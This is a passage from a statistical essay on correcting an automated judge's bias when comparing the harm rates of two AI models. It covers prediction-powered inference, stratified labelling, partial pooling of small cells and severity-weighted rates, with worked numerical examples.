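Suppose the experts find 42 failures among 400 random responses from B, and the judge flagged 27 of the 400. The judge undercounted by 15, or 3.75 percentage points. Adding this to its flag rate of 6.35% over all 2,000 responses gives an estimated failure rate of 10.1%.

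The adjustment estimates what Crayton calls signed bias, which is false positives minus misses. For A, 18 false positives minus 36 misses is −18, or −0.9 points over 2,000 responses. For B, 18 minus 91 is −73, or −3.65 points. The difference is 2.75 points, which is the entire false gap. Prediction-powered inference removes this gap regardless of the failure mix or the judge's preferences, as long as the labelled responses are a random sample of each model's responses. If some responses were more likely to be selected, the sampling weights from the previous section correct for that.

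The refined version, PPI++, starts from the experts' harm rate and adds λ × (flag rate over all responses − flag rate in the labelled sample). With λ = 1, this is the formula above. Fiedler gives the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.88 for A and 0.81 for B. If the judge is no better than chance, λ is zero and the estimate is the experts' harm rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't reduce to the experts' rate when the judge is uninformative. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, with Mistral Large as the judge and labels from both models, the interval for the difference in accuracy was 26 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 8 points wide with PPI++.

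The table compares the corrections on the two judges from the start of this section, assuming enough labels to ignore sampling error. Both models have a true harm rate of 10% throughout.

| Correction | Even-handed judge: A, B | Judge stricter on B: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1%, 6.35% | 9.1%, 9.1% |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled | 12.0%, 8.0% | 10.0%, 10.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen within harm categories | 12.0%, 8.0% | 10.0%, 10.0% |
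| Sensitivity standardised to each model's mix | 10.0%, 10.0% | 9.3%, 10.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference, own labels | 10.0%, 10.0% | 10.0%, 10.0% |

Standardising creates a false gap of 1.5 points when the judge does treat the models differently, so an evaluator should use it only after checking the table of kinds for a preference. Prediction-powered inference is right in both cases, but the labels must come from the same model version and the same sort of prompts as the unlabelled responses. Fiedler notes that a mismatch could bias a model-specific correction without showing up in the usual checks on the judge.

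### Does model-specific validation make strata needless?

Random labels from each model remove the bias whatever the mix of failures, so an evaluator who can get enough of them from every model can compare harm rates without knowing why the judge errs. As far as bias is concerned, she can reasonably skip the strata. The experts then don't have to grade subtlety, and she doesn't have to defend her choice of kinds of failure.

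The correction needs many labels. In the original example, 400 labels per model leave the difference in harm rates uncertain by about 2.8 points either way from labelling alone. The judge does help, since the margin would be 4.2 points without it. But the margin is still about as large as the false 2.75-point gap that the correction was meant to remove. The evaluator would have a range of about −2.8 to 2.8 points, which is better than a misleading estimate but too wide if she needs to know whether one model is two points worse.

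Stratifying the labeled sample can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose B's 400 labels are divided among the three score bands from the sampling example, with 47 going to flagged responses, 120 to unflagged responses with middling scores and 233 to those with low scores. The margin on B's harm rate then falls from about 2.3 points to 1.9. A random sample would need about 50% more labels to match that. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines stratification with prediction-powered inference. Part of the gain comes from choosing better responses to label and part from using the labels better, and *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) treats the two separately. These strata are based on judge scores, though, and they improve precision without explaining anything.

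Grading the failures by kind can also help the evaluator decide what to fix. If the judge misses subtle dosing errors from every model, a dosing reference may help, but if it misses them mainly in one model's prose, she should look at style. Grading by kind also gives early warning when a new model fails differently. She needs roughly a dozen labelled failures per model to notice that the share of subtle failures has risen from 10% to 60%, but about 41 to notice the resulting fall in sensitivity from 82% to 54.5%. A changed mix shows that the old sensitivity is no longer safe to use, though she can calculate the new one from the mix only if the judge is even-handed.

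### Small cells

Dividing failures by model and kind soon leaves very few failures in some cells, which can widen the margins of error and make the regression fail. If the judge had caught all 20 of B's blatant failures instead of 19, the odds of a catch in that cell would be infinite, and ordinary logistic regression would have no finite estimate for b. Merging neighbouring kinds solves the numerical problem but can bring back the false preference that comes from coarse strata.

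Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each cell alone and assuming that the judge is equally sensitive to a given kind of failure in every model. It treats the judge's sensitivity as varying across models around a shared average. The fewer failures a cell has, the more its estimate moves toward that average. Suppose the average for subtle failures is 40% and has the weight of 10 observed failures. If the judge catches 1 of a model's 5 subtle failures, the pooled estimate is (1 + 4)/(5 + 10), or 33%, rather than 20%. If it catches 10 of 50, which is also 20%, the pooled estimate is 23%.

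Dubois and colleagues use partial pooling for graders, with human graders varying around one average and AI graders around another. The same structure suits models within each kind of failure. Their examples use simulated data, so they show how to do the calculation but not how much real judges vary.

But pooling also shrinks estimates of a real preference towards zero, most strongly in small cells, where a preference is already hardest to see. With only two models, the data provide very little information about how much sensitivities vary between models, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Ten or twenty models are enough to estimate that variation. An evaluator comparing just two should show the raw counts beside the pooled figures.

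She should also decide in advance how small a gap she will treat as no gap. Dubois and colleagues suggest a range of about −0.18 to 0.18 in log odds, and treat two graders as equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lies inside it. At a sensitivity of 40%, this range is about 4 percentage points either way. For subtle failures in the original example, the interval extends 23 points either way, so she has not shown equivalence even though the observed gap is zero.

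### Plain or severity-weighted harm rates

All these corrections are meant to estimate the plain harm rate, which counts every failure equally, so a crude insult matters as much as a fatal overdose. Suppose A and B each fail on 200 of 2,000 prompts, a plain rate of 10%, but 20 of A's failures are severe and 100 of B's are. If a severe failure counts as 10 minor ones, A scores (180 + 200)/2,000 = 0.19 and B scores (100 + 1,000)/2,000 = 0.55.

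Which rate to use depends on the decision. The plain rate measures how often a model breaks the policy, which is what a developer checking compliance wants to know. Someone deciding which model to release cares more about expected harm, and calling A and B equal would seriously mislead them. But the weighted rate depends on the weight, which expert labels can't supply. With a weight of 2 instead of 10, the scores would be 0.11 and 0.15.

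Weighted rates are also less stable. Among 400 random responses from A, experts would find about 4 severe failures, and one more would raise the estimate by 0.025, or 13%. Oversampling the prompts most likely to produce severe failures helps if the evaluator keeps the sampling weights.

Weighting by severity doesn't correct for the spectrum effect, because the judge can miss severe failures as well as minor ones. The relevant sensitivity for a weighted rate is the share of total severity that the judge catches. If all of the judge's 91 misses on B were minor failures, it would catch 1,009 of 1,100 severity points, or 92%. If they were all severe, it would catch 190, or 17%. Its ordinary sensitivity is 54.5% in both cases. Prediction-powered inference can estimate the weighted rate directly, using the experts' severity scores instead of their yes-or-no labels.

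For most comparisons, it is safest to report the plain rate and the rate of severe failures side by side, each with its own correction, so that readers can apply their own weights. If the evaluator also wants a single weighted score, she should fix the weights before seeing the results, because for models this different the choice of weights can determine which one ranks first.
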